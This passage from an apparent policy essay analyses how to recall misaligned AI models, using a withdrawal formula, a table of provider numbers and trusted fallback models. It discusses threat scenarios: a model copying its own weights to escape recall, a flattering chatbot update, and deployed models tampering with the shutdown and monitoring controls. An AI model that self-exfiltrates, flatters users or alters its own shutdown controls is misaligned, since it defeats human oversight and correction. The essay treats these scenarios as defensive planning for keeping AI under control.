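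This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. It is less reassuring for people without that control, since if a few dozen people controlled all the machines, everyone else would find it very hard to correct the situation. AI systems also mostly serve companies and ministries, which can pursue their own growth against the wishes of the people in them. An owner's formal control means less if nobody in the organisation can follow the system's decisions.

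Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism. He argues that gradual accounts show society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition because they include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In the past, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed course, and he expects the same with AI. But he also thinks that fear of what AI might become could itself cause serious social conflict.

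*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, with better information and help from capable AI. This works only if they can still reduce their reliance on AI when they see the need. That gets harder each year that firms train fewer people, and under the earlier surplus formula, the loss from withdrawing a capability grows as fewer people choose to do without AI. People could respond in time if they watched for the right signs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision.

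One half of the gradual account has better evidence than the other. Customers who build a system into their work find it expensive to remove, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But nobody has seen a society lose influence over its institutions through dependence on AI. The oil states are a loose comparison because their governments still need human soldiers and officials.

### Four cases

Which kind of withdrawal would work depends on whether the models that users would switch to have the same flaw and whether the harm ends when people lose access.

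| | Harm ends with access | Harm continues after access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one model | a flattering chatbot update: model withdrawal works | a model that has copied its weights elsewhere: neither works |
| Flaw in the substitutes too | a flaw common to a training method: only capability withdrawal works | an economy in which no single model is at fault: neither works |

Real cases fall between these corners, and a short formula covers them. Suppose that a model causes harm *H* each month. Let *d* be the share of that harm that would continue after everyone lost access, and let *s* be the share of the rest that substitutes would cause in its place. Then

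model withdrawal removes *H* · (1 − *d*) · (1 − *s*),

capability withdrawal removes *H* · (1 − *d*).

The difference is *H* · (1 − *d*) · *s*. Withdrawing the capability has much greater drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only when *s* is large and *d* is small. The formula leaves out the harm that substitutes were already doing to their own users, which withdrawing the capability would also stop. If the rates in Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident carried over to ordinary use, and no harm continued afterwards, *s* would be about 0.15 for users who moved to Sonnet 5 and 0.48 for those who moved to Opus 4.8. Withdrawing the one model would then remove most of the harm in the first case and about half in the second.

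The flattering GPT-4o update is an easy case. OpenAI restored the previous version, which stopped the flattery the update had introduced. Some users may already have acted on bad advice, but neither kind of withdrawal could have undone that.

When a model has copied its weights elsewhere, its provider should still switch off the hosted version, because the original may share the copy's aims and could help it. But this would not stop the copy. Closing every similar hosted model would not stop it either, and would deprive defenders of tools they might need to find it. Useful measures include searching for the server, asking cloud companies who has recently rented enough computing power to run the copy, and cutting off the machine. Chips with expiring licences would also help if the copy were running on them.

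When a flaw comes from a training method that several providers use, moving users from one of them to another achieves little. Every provider that used the method would have to withdraw the affected models at about the same time. Regulators could define the class of models to withdraw by training method instead of by a score θ, so that users could keep any older models without the flaw, just as people kept their refrigerators under the Montreal Protocol. But if every model above a certain score had the flaw, withdrawing the flawed models would also withdraw the capability. If any of them had open weights, some copies would stay in use.

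In the economy where the harm has no single source, people would still lack the staff and skills to manage without AI, so ending access would replace one harm with another. They would have to rebuild those skills first and then reduce their reliance gradually. Preserving the skills would be far easier, for example by requiring hospitals, utilities and armies to practise working without AI.

A case can move from one corner to another while people are still debating it. The flaw spreads to other models if rivals train on the faulty model's answers, and the harm continues after access ends if the model gets hold of its own weights or customers lay off their staff. These changes make correction harder, so a provider that is unsure whether a model is faulty has a reason to withdraw it early and investigate afterwards.

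### Many providers or few

Having more providers makes it easier to recall one model but harder to withdraw the capability. The table shows both effects, using the earlier logit formula with equal providers and 2 per cent of choices going to the no-AI option. The last column is calculated as if each provider had an independent 90 per cent chance of obeying a withdrawal order.

| Providers | Users' loss if one withdraws, in units of 1/*α* | Chance that all would obey, per cent |
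|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 81 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 35 |

With one provider, a government needs only one company's cooperation to withdraw either the model or the capability. But recalling the model then also takes the capability away from users. Officials and managers would hesitate to order a recall except in an emergency, and a misaligned model might stay in use because nobody was willing to do without it. A second provider reduces users' loss from a recall by about five-sixths, and each later one reduces it by much less. Judged by these figures alone, two to four providers with hosted models would be a good compromise.

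The figures are optimistic for small numbers of providers, because if one of two withdrew, the other would have to serve about twice as many people overnight. They may be pessimistic for large numbers, because ten companies under the same country's laws would not decide independently. Nobody chooses the number of providers, and once a developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, the chance that everyone would comply drops close to zero, however few hosted services there are.

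The risk of the first critical try also rises with the number of providers. If each provider has an independent 2 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system that it cannot withdraw, the chance that at least one will do so is 2 per cent with one provider and 18 per cent with ten. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of one developer gaining the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, so restraint by the leader would only delay the danger.

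Having only one provider has dangers of its own. Carlsmith's protection against a single dominant AI depends on others being strong enough to resist it, and a monopoly would weaken that protection. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that it could be rational for a single AI agent to leave people with formal authority but no real influence, even if it faced no competition and its goal of serving their welfare was correctly specified. A monopoly would avoid Critch's race between companies, but it would not ensure that people kept control.

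### Keeping a trusted fallback

A trusted fallback model could make recalls cheap even when the recalled model has few rivals. The fallback should have a long record of good conduct, or be too weak to do serious damage or deceive the people who check it. Suppose the translation agency earned $1,000 a month using model A, which has no rivals, and could earn $880 using an older model that the developer keeps available. Recalling model A would then cost the agency $120 a month instead of $600, plus the cost of switching.

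Developers already use fallbacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Keeping old weights in storage, as Anthropic has promised to do, isn't enough for a sudden recall. The developer also needs spare chips to serve everyone at once, and customers need to know that their software still works with the older model, which they could test by sending it a small share of their ordinary work every month.

A fallback model from the same family may share the fault, so the safest fallback would be a model trained before the developer adopted the suspect method. If every provider kept such a model, even a flaw common to the whole industry would be less disruptive to remove, because users would return to an older model instead of going without AI.

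But a fallback loses value as newer models improve. Customers build their work around abilities the old model lacks, until switching to it feels like having no AI at all and a recall is disruptive again. The developer can update the fallback to a newer model, which will be more useful but will have been in use for less time. It may also share flaws that the newer methods introduced, and if it does, both models may need recalling.

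A fallback does little to stop a model that has copied itself or to help a society that has lost the skills to work without AI. It also needs protection from the model it is meant to replace. AI systems that write code for their developers could write the software that monitors models, moves users to a fallback or shuts a system down. A developer can avoid repeating the Viking 1 engineers' mistake by keeping the shutdown controls on machines the deployed model cannot reach, and by having people or a trusted older model check every change to those controls.
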